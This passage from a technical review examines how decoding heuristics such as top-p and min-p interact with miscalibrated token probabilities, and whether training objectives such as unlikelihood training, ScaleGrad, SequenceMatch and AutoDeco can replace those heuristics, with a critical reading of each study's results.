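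Suppose that in some context a rule removes tokens with a total probability of 8%, and people choose one of those tokens 8% of the time. The model may have put half of that probability on words that fit and half on words that nobody would write there. The totals would still match, but the rule would remove both 8% of human choices and an error that would otherwise occur once in 25 draws. Garcés Arias and colleagues themselves note that matching totals do not rule out model error.

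Even the total probability a model gives to a set of likely words may be wrong in particular contexts. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. If the probabilities were right, the top-p set at $p=0.9$ would contain the actual next word at least 90% of the time. The set contained the word less often than that, and the shortfall was greatest where the model was most certain. The models tended to put too much probability on a few function words when writers used a wider range of words. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated.

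Ravfogel and colleagues then adjusted $p$ to the entropy of each context so that the set did contain the next word 90% of the time. With the 350-million-parameter model they used, this correction barely changed the quality of the generated text, which had a MAUVE of 0.933 compared with 0.920 for ordinary top-p.

To check individual probabilities, researchers need a language whose true probabilities they know. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made one by training a GPT-2-type network on 1.5 million sentences and treating its output, sampled at a temperature of 0.85, as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output and compared their probabilities with the true ones. For a sentence $x$ the error is

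$$\text{error}(x)=\log p_{\text{model}}(x)-\log p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

The models underestimated the probability of most new sentences from the language. Any imperfect model must do this on average, because its mean error in log probability over such sentences is minus the KL divergence. The more informative findings are that the underestimation was worse for rarer sentences and that the models overestimated the probability of sentences the researchers had scrambled. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

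If models of natural language make the same errors, truncation removes both malformed text that the model gave too much probability and rare but well-formed text that it already gave too little. The experiment used small models and sentences of at most 128 tokens, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Valid and invalid words at the same ranks

Truncation works well only if the model ranks suitable tokens above unsuitable ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often fail to do this, so the model distribution itself limits diversity and changing the cutoff can't solve the problem. The paper calls a token valid if it can still lead to an acceptable output. A distribution has order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one, and shape calibration if each token's probability is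 proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it.

In one experiment, researchers had Qwen3.5-35B write a very short story that began with "In". They forced it to continue with a low-ranked token, let it finish by greedy search, and had a language model grade each story out of 10. The token at rank 201 led to a story set in "Obsidian City", which scored 10. The token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded", and the story scored 7. At rank 35,007, "Darth" led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, which also scored 10. Any cutoff that keeps both "Obsidian" and "Darth" also keeps "Ineeded".

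The extended test covered three consecutive steps, with 100 candidates sampled per step from the top 1,000. Even the best possible cutoff lost either valid tokens or precision, and the trade-off worsened with each step. Larger models did slightly better overall, but with precision fixed at 80%, they did not reliably keep more of the valid continuations.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate the disorder. The grader agreed with people on only about 81% of 100 sampled texts, and labelling mistakes make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. Order calibration is also very demanding, because it tests whether a model separates good options from bad ones, not whether it matches the data. Few people would begin a story with "In Darth", while typos are fairly common, so a model that matched human writing exactly could still rank a typo above a valid opening.

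### How losses compound

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that small failures of order can add up to a large loss over a whole text. Local precision here is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and local recall is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. Over a text of $d$ tokens, both multiply:

$$\text{precision}=\prod_{t=1}^{d}\alpha_t,\qquad \text{recall}=\prod_{t=1}^{d}\beta_t$$

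where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are suitable averages of local precision and recall at step $t$. Call a step hard if keeping the precision loss $-\log\alpha_t$ at or below $\eta$ forces a recall loss $-\log\beta_t$ of at least $\rho$. If a text has $m$ hard steps and its overall precision is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{recall}\le\exp\!\Big(-\rho\,\Big(m-\frac{-\log(1-\delta)}{\eta}\Big)_{\!+}\Big)$$

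where the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The proof works like a budget. Suppose a text has 20 hard steps, and a local precision of 95% or more always costs at least 30% of the valid continuations. To keep overall precision at 80%, at most four steps can fall below 95%, because $0.95^5$ is already less than 0.8. The other 16 steps each lose at least 30%, which leaves at most $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%, of all valid texts.

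The theorem doesn't show how many hard steps real texts have. It also assumes that the sampler picks uniformly from the tokens it keeps, which ordinary samplers don't do. If a rule keeps 10 valid tokens with 99% of the probability and 90 invalid tokens with the other 1%, its local precision in the theorem is 10%, but an ordinary sampler would choose a valid token 99% of the time. So the theorem does not prove that every cutoff rule must lose this much diversity, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that it does.

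Diversity can suffer even if the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, because probability may fall too steeply from one valid token to the next. Suppose a model must name a random digit, all ten digits rank first, and each token is $q$ times as probable as the one before. The chance of a valid answer is then $1-q^{10}$ (treating the vocabulary as infinite), so a 99% chance requires $q$ to be at most 0.63. At that value, the top digit makes up 37% of the valid answers and the last one 0.6%, which gives the same entropy as 5.6 equally likely digits. If the model names four digits in a row, all four are valid 96% of the time, but the effective number of sequences is only about 10% of the possible 10,000.

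Raising the temperature makes the digits more equally likely but also gives more probability to other tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under this simplified distribution, diversity at a fixed level of validity falls exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice. They observed the same pattern in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for sequences of two to four digits. Such tests don't show that the model has failed to match its training data, since people who make up "random" digits don't choose them uniformly either.

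### What the oracle experiments imply

Banayeeanzade and colleagues separated errors of order from errors of shape by building an "oracle" cutoff, which uses information no real decoder has. At each step, the oracle is given the number of valid tokens, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many of the highest-ranked tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, the oracle reached perfect validity and perfect diversity at a suitable temperature, because the model had ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because none of them put the cutoff in the right place at every step.

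In this task the cutoff rules hid something the model had learned, since its ranking was enough to separate states from other words. The decoding rule was not the only cause, because the model's uneven probabilities created the need for a cutoff and a high temperature. For random digits, the oracle often came close to a perfect score across four model families. It fell well short when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, because the model ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones and knowing how many to keep was no longer enough.

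An experiment on open-ended writing used an oracle that identifies valid tokens. The oracle applied to the first two tokens only, and the model then finished normally. For each of the other rules, the reported result is the most diverse one with at least 80% validity, found by searching over temperatures and settings. The average semantic distance between outputs was 0.40 with the oracle, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with either top-p or no truncation.

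Part of the oracle's lead may come from choosing uniformly among about 1,000 valid tokens, while the other rules still favoured the most probable ones. The oracle's lead over top-k is also smaller than the spread of the scores, about 0.15 either way. But the experiment shows that the model could write acceptable text after openings it would almost never have chosen. To recover those openings, a decoder would need more than the next-token probabilities. It could, for example, complete each candidate and check the result, as the researchers did to label their tokens, but that would take thousands of trial completions for a single word.

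## Can better training objectives replace decoding heuristics?

A decoding heuristic doesn't change the model's probabilities, so their errors can come back when someone switches to another rule. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues proposed repairing the probabilities by changing the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. If that worked completely, plain samples from the new model would be at least as good as truncated samples from an ordinary one. Most of the main experiments test how much better the new model does under greedy or beam search, and none makes quite this comparison.

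### The case against maximum likelihood

Top-k and nucleus sampling do not correct the model's poor token probabilities, which Welleck and colleagues attribute to two flaws in maximum-likelihood training. First, this training fits the whole distribution without giving extra weight to the top of the ranking, which is the only part greedy search uses. Second, it trains the model to predict single tokens in human text, so it does not correct the errors that build up when the model continues its own output.

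Their evidence came from a 16-layer network trained on over 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it 50 words of an article and used greedy search to generate the next 100. Repeats made up 43% of the four-word sequences in these continuations, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also favored repeats when predicting the next word of human text. Its top-ranked word was among the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the writer's actual word.

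Both comparisons measure the model's top choices against the full range of human choices, so even a perfect model could look repetitive. Suppose people continue some sentence with "the" 10% of the time and otherwise choose equally among 300 rarer words. A perfect model's top choice would be "the", which has almost certainly occurred recently.

Sampling words from the model is a fairer test. With nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, the same network repeated only 1.5% of four-word runs, and about 46% of its next words were among the recent ones, slightly less than for the writers' words. So greedy search accounts for most of the 43%. The model's probabilities contain errors, as the high perplexity of GPT-2's plain samples showed, and they may be especially poor inside a loop, because the model had few loops in human text to learn from. But these figures don't establish that its distribution as a whole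 favours repetition.

### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training keeps the usual incentive to predict the correct next token and adds a penalty for putting probability on tokens that should not come next. At step $t$, the token-level version minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $C_t$ contains every token in it except the correct next one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty (usually 1). If a training text runs "The soup was hot and the tea was warm", then "hot" belongs to $C_t$ when the model predicts "warm". Giving "hot" a probability of 0.30 costs 0.36, and giving it 0.90 costs 2.30. Common words are nearly always somewhere in the earlier text, so the penalty also pushes the model towards rarer words.

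The sequence-level version applies the penalty to the model's own output. The model uses greedy search to continue 50 tokens of human text for another 100 tokens, and training then lowers the probability of each token that belongs to a repeated run. Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 updates, about half using this penalty and the rest using the loss from the earlier training. The table shows the share of repeated four-word runs for each kind of training.

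| Training | Greedy search | Beam search | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 0.4% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 0.03% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 0.07% | 26.72 |

The repetition rate in human text was 0.6%. With both kinds of unlikelihood training, beam search produced a rate close to that, and perplexity rose only slightly. Perplexity rose more for a medium-sized GPT-2, which reached 18.49 with sequence-level training, compared with 15.82 for a copy fine-tuned on the same text in the ordinary way. Under greedy decoding, the model with sequence-level training had a repetition rate of 4%, compared with 46% for the copy.

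When Welleck and colleagues sampled from the model with both kinds of training (the nucleus column), it repeated itself about a ninth as often as people do. Its continuations contained 32,400 different words, compared with 26,900 for the ordinary model and 19,800 for human text. A correction strong enough for greedy search is evidently too strong for sampling. This is probably hard to avoid, because even when a model matches human writing, its most probable text can be untypical, like the run of 100 heads from the biased coin. Making that text look typical may require moving the rest of the distribution away from human frequencies.

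In the human evaluation, people saw two continuations of the same text and chose the more natural one. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both kinds of training to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. Its lead was smaller when the ordinary model used a better decoding rule. It won 59% of comparisons against nucleus sampling (47 to 33) and 60% against beam blocking (50 to 34), a heuristic that stops beam search from repeating any run of four words. Neither of these smaller leads was statistically significant.

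A smaller group of language-technology researchers preferred the new model much more clearly, by 30 to 6 over nucleus sampling and 25 to 9 over beam blocking. They didn't know which model had written which text, but they knew the typical faults of language models and may have judged those faults more harshly. The comparison with nucleus sampling also changed both the training and the decoding rule. It shows that unlikelihood training with beam search can compete with ordinary training and nucleus sampling, but not whether people would prefer the new model if both models used nucleus sampling.

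A further experiment suggests that the method doesn't depend entirely on penalising repeats. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model had generated, whether or not they were repeats, and repetition in greedy output still fell from 43% to 25%. Perhaps penalising any of the model's own greedy output helps, since so much of it is repetitive.

### A repetition penalty inside the loss

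Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, object that unlikelihood training is itself a heuristic, because it assumes that repetition is unnatural. In arithmetic, for instance, an answer may need the same digit many times. A short calculation supports the objection. Suppose that only one earlier token is in question, and that people really write it next with probability $q$. If the model gives it probability $p$, the expected token-level loss depends on $p$ through

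$$-q\log p-(1+\alpha)(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at

$$p=\frac{q}{q+(1+\alpha)(1-q)}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the best possible model halves the odds of the earlier token. If "hot" is correct 40% of the time, the model should learn to give it a probability of 25%. More data or a larger network would not remove this error, because it comes from the objective.

The link to decoding is even closer for ScaleGrad, a method from Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*. During training, ScaleGrad multiplies the probability of every token that has not yet occurred in the text by a number $\gamma$ below 1, rescales the distribution, and applies the ordinary loss to the result. To make up for this handicap, the model has to give new tokens more probability. At generation the handicap is gone, so the extra probability remains. A model that fits this objective perfectly has

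$$p_\theta(v)\propto\begin{cases}p^*(v)/\gamma & \text{if } v \text{ is new}\\ p^*(v) & \text{if } v \text{ has occurred before}\end{cases}$$

where $p^*$ is again the distribution of human text. With $\gamma=0.2$, an earlier "hot" falls from 0.40 to 0.12. A perfect maximum-likelihood model would give exactly the same output if a decoding rule divided the probability of every earlier token by five and rescaled. In this ideal case the objective does not replace the heuristic at all, but builds it into the parameters.

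Real networks don't reach the ideal, so the two approaches can still differ. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia and generated text with greedy search. Repeats made up 42% of three-word runs after ordinary training, 29% after token-level unlikelihood training and 14% after ScaleGrad, compared with about 4% in human text. Perplexity rose from 13.2 to 16.1 with unlikelihood training and to 14.2 with ScaleGrad. Two native speakers judged continuations of 100 texts and preferred ScaleGrad to ordinary training 84% of the time and to unlikelihood training 70.5% of the time.

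One experiment directly compares training objectives with a decoding heuristic, a ban on repeated three-word sequences, on the task of describing an image in a paragraph. The descriptions are scored with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human descriptions.

| Training | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 10.5 | 22.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| ScaleGrad | 19.4 | 24.6 |

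The ban helped the ordinary model more than either objective did. ScaleGrad improved the result slightly more, but unlikelihood training did not. Lin and colleagues likewise found that top-k sampling reduced repetition in GPT-2's text even after ScaleGrad training.

A new objective has an advantage in tasks where random sampling works badly. In summarising newspaper articles, nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$ lowered the word-overlap score from 48.7 to 42.3, while ScaleGrad raised it to 49.3 because it could be combined with beam search. However, that system still used decoding heuristics, including the ban on repeated three-word runs.

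Lin and colleagues also criticise unlikelihood training on mathematical grounds, but this criticism seems to be mistaken. They argue that it can lower the probability of the correct token when a penalised token has a probability above $1/(1+\alpha)$, because the gradient for the correct token then has a size greater than 1. Training follows the sign of the gradient and does not simply try to make it smaller. With one penalised token, the gradient of the loss for the correct token's logit is

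$$p_\theta(x_t)\Big(1-\alpha\frac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\Big)-1$$

where $p_{\text{neg}}$ is the penalised token's probability. This is always negative, so each update raises the logit. If the correct token has probability 0.2, the penalised one has 0.6 and $\alpha=1$, the gradient is −1.1, compared with −0.8 in ordinary training. The push towards the correct token gets stronger, as the original analysis by Welleck and colleagues says.

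Some of the repetition may come from the training data rather than the objective. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Repetition Dropout, a 2023 method that randomly blocks the network's attention to repeated words during training. It lowered repetition substantially, and the analysis behind it attributes the success of several other methods to their also penalising repetition in the training data. If that is right, the ordinary model had correctly learned how repetitive its data was, and the new objectives train this away. Users who need a contract that repeats its terms exactly can switch off a decoding penalty, but not a penalty that has already shaped the model's parameters.

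### SequenceMatch treats generation as imitation

Cundy and Ermon wanted an objective that doesn't single out repetition. They start from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act like an expert from records of the expert's actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the training text. Exposure bias is then like the problem of a self-driving car trained only on recordings of good drivers, which has no examples of how to get back onto the road after drifting off it.

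The maximum-likelihood loss gives zero weight to contexts that never occur in human text, so it does not constrain what the model does in them. Two models can have the same perplexity even if one returns to the topic after a nonsensical word and the other continues with more nonsense.

SequenceMatch changes the measure of error so that contexts reached only by the model count too. Let $P(x)$ be how often human text contains a given pair of text so far and next action, and let $Q(x)$ be how often the model's generation contains it. (Both give slightly less weight to later positions.) Training reduces a chi-squared divergence between $P$ and an equal mixture of the two:

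$$\chi^2\Big(P\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\Big)=\frac12\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

The formula is symmetric in $P$ and $Q$. Earlier, the forward KL divergence penalized omitting a real token with 4% probability about five times as much as adding a spurious one with the same probability. Here the penalty for either error is about 0.02. The divergence also can't exceed 1, while the forward KL divergence has no upper limit. This weakens the incentive to spread a little probability over everything.

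Nobody knows $P(x)$ for a whole text, so the formula can't be computed directly. It can be rewritten as a search for a scoring function $r$ that separates human moves from the model's:

$$2\chi^2=\max_r\Big(\mathbb E_P[r]-\mathbb E_Q[r]-\tfrac14\mathbb E_P[r^2]-\tfrac14\mathbb E_Q[r^2]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb E_P$ averages over human text and $\mathbb E_Q$ averages over the model's own samples. Both are easy to estimate. The best $r$ is $2(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, which is 2 for a move that only people make and −2 for one that only the model makes.

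Training a second network to supply $r$ would set up a contest between two networks, which is notoriously unstable. Cundy and Ermon instead adapt a method from robotics-style imitation learning that obtains $r$ from the language model's own logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training makes no use of the logits' overall level. SequenceMatch uses that level as an estimate of how promising the text so far is. If $\ell(a\mid s)$ is the logit of action $a$ after text $s$, and $s'$ is the text that results,

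$$r(s,a)=\ell(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp \ell(a\mid s)$$

where $\gamma$ is now the factor that discounts later positions. One network then both generates the text and scores it.

The model also gets a new action, a backspace that deletes the last token. Human text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon occasionally insert a random token followed by a backspace into the training text. Truncation has to reject a token by its probability alone, before its effect on later text is known. With a backspace, the model can draw an unsuitable token, process it as part of the context, and then remove it. In a French translation, for example, the model wrote "bureaut", deleted the last token and produced "bureau". When Cundy and Ermon inserted wrong digits into four arithmetic answers, the model deleted them every time but did not always reach the right result.

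These steps add considerable computation because the model has to generate samples throughout training, although a store of 1,000 recent samples lets the system use each one several times. On long texts, a training step took about five times as long as with maximum likelihood. Training began with maximum likelihood, which still made up 20% of the final loss.

### The comparison on Llama-2-7B

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on web pages. They prompted each version with 256 tokens of a page and had it generate 256 more. All results except the contrastive row come from sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

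| Method | MAUVE | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.56 | 6.99 |
| Maximum likelihood, contrastive search | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.35 | – |
| Unlikelihood | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.57 | 7.10 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.56 | 7.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.56 | 7.13 |

SequenceMatch had the highest MAUVE score, but its lead is small compared with the uncertainties, which come from only two draws of 1,000 samples. If these are standard errors, the lead is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference over maximum likelihood and 0.7 times over unlikelihood training, so neither would be significant by the usual standard. SequenceMatch's slightly higher perplexity is unsurprising, since only maximum likelihood training optimizes perplexity alone.

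Maximum likelihood training did no better with a backspace than without one, so the backspace alone doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement comes either from the new divergence alone or from combining it with the backspace. The table doesn't include a version with the divergence but no backspace, so we can't tell which.

Contrastive search scores only 0.35 on diversity, but this may be due more to its settings than to the method. The original table calls it "contrastive sampling" and doesn't give the settings. In the seven-model comparison by Garces Arias and colleagues, settings that suited GPT-2 made newer models repeat themselves, and the low score here would fit that pattern.

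The table's most important omission for the question of replacing truncation is a row for top-k or top-p sampling. A developer could apply either to the ordinary model with no extra training, so without that row the table can't show that SequenceMatch makes them unnecessary. The table also has no human ratings, and MAUVE has disagreed with human preferences before. Generation always needs some decoding rule, so a better objective could at most make plain sampling good enough.

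Cundy and Ermon's smaller experiments also tend to favor SequenceMatch. On English-to-French translation, it scored 36 or 37 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 31 for maximum likelihood, with an uncertainty of up to 4 points. The choice of divergence mattered a great deal. On an arithmetic task, SequenceMatch reached 85–90% accuracy with the chi-squared divergence but only 60% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. SequenceMatch avoids a hand-written rule about repetition, but its designers still had to find a suitable divergence by experiment.

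### Contrastive training prepares a model for a decoding rule

The researchers who introduced contrastive search added SimCTG, contrastive training that spreads out a model's internal vectors, to support that decoding heuristic rather than replace it. Su and Collier later concluded in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* that most models don't need this training.

Without retraining, contrastive search also worked on tasks other than open-ended writing. A 2-billion-parameter code model solved 22.0% of the programming problems in HumanEval with contrastive search, 18.9% with beam search and 11.0% with nucleus sampling. Su and Collier point out that retraining a model the size of GPT-3 would be too expensive for most users. SimCTG addressed a defect that researchers had seen in one small model and wrongly attributed to the whole class of models, and other training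 remedies could have the same problem.

### Retests on newer models

Unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad date from when GPT-2 was a standard test model, and their benefits may not carry over to models that repeat themselves less. Repetition loops are now rarer but still occur. *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes another decoding rule against repetition, calls them uncommon in leading services but documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the programming tool Cursor.

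*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a repeated phrase dominated the passages a Llama model wrote to continue Wikipedia articles. The rate was 26.6% with greedy search and 5.9% with top-p sampling at $p=0.9$. Pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs, raised these rates to about 63% and 12–15%, even after further training.

Their analysis helps explain why a small change in probabilities can have a large effect. If a loop must continue for $\ell$ more steps to dominate a passage, and the chance of staying in it is at most $\rho$ at each step, the probability that it lasts that long is at most $\rho^{\ell}$. For 50 steps, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers this limit from 61% to 8%. Under top-p sampling, $\rho$ becomes exactly 1 if the loop's next token alone reaches the threshold $p$, because truncation removes every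 other token. Training can prevent this by keeping other good tokens probable enough to remain after truncation. In a test on the unpruned model, changing two tokens at the start of each loop, using only the top two candidates, reduced the share of looping passages under greedy search from 26.6% to 10.8%.

Lee and colleagues then compared old and new objectives on pruned models, using top-p sampling at $p=0.9$ in every case. All versions used distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the original model's next-token probabilities.

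| Training after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B: loops / MAUVE | Llama-2-13B: loops / MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% / 0.61 | 1.1% / 0.81 |
| with unlikelihood | 5.4% / 0.61 | 1.5% / 0.79 |
| with ScaleGrad | 7.8% / 0.66 | 1.2% / 0.82 |
| with RePAIR | 2.2% / 0.68 | 0.5% / 0.81 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% / 0.64 | 0.1% / 0.84 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% / 0.73 | 0.0% / 0.87 |

Token-level unlikelihood training reduced loops in one model and slightly increased them in the other. It also increased them in an instruction-following version of Llama, from 2.0% to 3.1%. ScaleGrad did not reduce loops in any of the three models. These results suggest that a general penalty on earlier words adds little once a sampler is in place. They are not a direct replication of the early results, because pruned models are a special case and top-p sampling had already prevented many loops.

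FOCUS, which changes the weights in distillation to discourage tokens that the original model considers unlikely, produced far fewer loops. But when a large language model compared its text with text from ordinary distillation, each method won 40.1% of the comparisons. Removing loops from about one passage in twenty evidently had little effect on the judge's preference. The study had no human ratings to check this against.

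Penalising every earlier word is also indiscriminate. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that unlikelihood losses can punish ordinary grammatical words, and that the loss grows without limit when the model is almost certain of a token such as a comma. The gradient on that token's logit is only $\alpha p$, so its effect is limited, but it is strongest where the model is most confident, rightly or wrongly.

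A narrower penalty avoids much of this. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected loops from the output of Qwen3 models on maths problems. They penalised a repeated passage only from its third occurrence, and only after the text that had preceded it, so the same words carried no penalty elsewhere. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they added this penalty to a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

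The share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 7.55% to 2.92%, but accuracy on competition problems rose only from 23.0% to 23.7%. A separate loss that taught the model when to stop raised accuracy to 26.3%, and combining the two raised it to 27.8%. Most wrong answers on these problems apparently have causes other than loops, so even a successful cure for repetition improves accuracy only a little.

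RePAIR differs from the penalties in that it also teaches the model what to write instead. Lee and colleagues cut each looping passage just before the loop begins and let the original, unpruned model write another continuation. If $\ell^{+}$ and $\ell^{-}$ are the average losses per token on the good and the looping continuation, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ m+\ell^{+}-\ell^{-}\big)$$

which pushes the good continuation ahead by a margin of at least $m$. About 4,000 such pairs were enough. The good continuations came from top-p sampling, so the pruned model learned to avoid loops by imitating text that a decoding heuristic had helped to produce.

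## Can a model learn its own decoding rule?

Unlikelihood training and SequenceMatch change a model's probabilities so that a simple decoding rule might be enough. More recently, researchers have tried to bring the decoding rule itself into training. Some keep the model fixed and train a small extra network to set the temperature or cutoff during generation. Others train the model on text generated under a hand-set rule, which builds the rule's effect into the parameters.

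Nearly all the tests use problems in maths, programming or science, which a computer can mark. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of $k$ attempts.

### AutoDeco sets temperature and top-p at every token

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, object to calling language models "end-to-end" systems while people still choose the temperature and top-p by hand. Their method, AutoDeco, adds two small networks, or heads, to an existing model. At each step the heads take the vector $h_t$ from which the model computes its logits, and use it to predict a temperature and a top-p threshold:

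$$\hat\tau_t=f(h_t),\qquad \hat p_t=g(h_t,\hat\tau_t)$$

These settings apply to the next token only, and the heads then predict new ones. This adds about 1.7% to generation time.

Nobody knows the ideal temperature for a particular token, so the heads learn from the ordinary next-token loss on training text rather than from labelled examples. This requires a derivative, which measures how the loss would change if the threshold moved slightly, and a hard cutoff doesn't provide a useful one. In the soup example, every threshold above 0.80 and up to 0.90 keeps the same four words, so the loss is flat across that range and jumps at its ends. If the training text continues with "salty", the loss is infinite throughout the range, and nothing indicates that a higher threshold would help.

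During training, AutoDeco therefore replaces the cutoff with a soft mask. It ranks the tokens by probability, multiplies each probability by a weight, and rescales. If $c(v)$ is the total probability of token $v$ and all the tokens ranked above it, the weight is

$$m(v)=\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\max(0,\;c(v)-\hat p_t)\big)$$

with $\alpha=30$. Tokens within the threshold keep their full weight, and the others fade out smoothly. With a threshold of 0.85, "thin" gets a weight of 0.22, "salty" 0.037 and "green" 0.011. After rescaling, "salty" has a probability of about 0.003, so its loss is finite and falls as the threshold rises. The mask is not an exact stand-in for the real cutoff. Ordinary top-p keeps the token that crosses the threshold and gives "thin" 0.11, whereas the soft mask gives it only 0.027.

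The model's own parameters stay fixed during training. The heads need only about 400 steps, on about 6,000 solutions to maths problems. Wang and colleagues sampled these solutions from the models themselves and kept those that passed a filter (rejection sampling).

What the heads learn follows from the loss. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of next tokens in the training solutions. Without a cutoff, the best temperature $\tau$ in a given context satisfies

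$$\sum_v p^*(v)\,z_v=\sum_v p_\tau(v)\,z_v$$

so the average logit is the same for the tokens in the solutions as for tokens drawn at that temperature. If the model's probabilities already matched the solutions, the answer would be a temperature of 1 and no truncation. In principle, then, the heads learn to correct the model's distribution where it departs from the training solutions, and leave it alone elsewhere.

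Wang and colleagues found that the raw signal needed adjusting. At many positions the model's top token is the right one, and the loss there is lowest at a temperature near zero. They therefore ignore a random share of these easy positions, for example 60%. Doing so can overcorrect. Suppose the model gives its top token a probability of 0.9, and the token is right 90% of the time. Among the positions that remain, it is right only 78% of the time. If there is just one alternative token, the heads would learn a temperature of about 1.7, although the model's original probabilities were accurate. Another adjustment gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, which would otherwise push temperatures up. People still choose the share of ignored positions and the steepness $\alpha$, so some of the hand-tuning has moved from generation into training.

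### AutoDeco compared with plain sampling and tuned settings

Wang and colleagues tested AutoDeco on four sets of competition maths problems and four general benchmarks, which cover science questions, questions from many other subjects, programming and following instructions. They drew 128 answers for each problem. The table gives average pass@1 scores.

| Model | Maths: greedy / plain / AutoDeco | General: greedy / plain / AutoDeco |
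|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.67 / 43.86 / 47.05 | 48.43 / 46.35 / 49.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.83 / 35.59 / 38.24 | 33.24 / 35.70 / 37.26 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.17 / 57.41 / 57.47 | 68.84 / 69.03 / 70.24 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.92 / 69.16 / 71.22 | 67.00 / 67.56 / 67.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.92 / 60.79 / 62.06 | 56.56 / 58.63 / 59.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.46 / 68.30 / 68.34 | 63.22 / 63.23 / 63.49 |

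AutoDeco has the highest average in every row, including on general tasks, although its heads were trained only on maths. The gains over plain sampling range from almost nothing to 3.4 points. On maths, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 0.06 points. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because its answers are shorter than the other models', so the sampling settings have less effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, gained only 0.04.

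Wang and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on general tasks, about the same as on maths. This is the average of a 4.0-point gain over greedy search and a 1.6-point gain over plain sampling. The comparison with plain sampling is more informative because this model performs poorly with greedy search.

The gains did not come with less variety among solutions. Given 64 attempts per maths problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 76.3% with AutoDeco and 72.7% with plain sampling.

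Plain sampling is a weak baseline on such tasks, because many developers recommend a lower temperature or some truncation. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared AutoDeco with the best fixed settings they could find by searching on the test problems. They tried temperatures in steps of 0.1, kept the best, and then did the same for top-p. AutoDeco scored within a point of these settings each time. They conclude that AutoDeco is better than any tuning possible in practice, since developers can't see the test problems.

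This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A developer might lose very little by tuning the settings on similar problems, but the comparison doesn't include that option. The near tie also leaves it unclear how much the token-by-token adjustment contributes. If the ideal settings vary a lot within a text, a rule that can change them at every token should clearly beat the best fixed setting. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the heads on Qwen3-235B-Thinking predicted average settings close to those people had already chosen by hand for two smaller models in the same series. The heads averaged a temperature of 0.61 and a top-p of 0.93, while the recommended settings for the smaller models are 0.6 and 0.95, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues report in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026).

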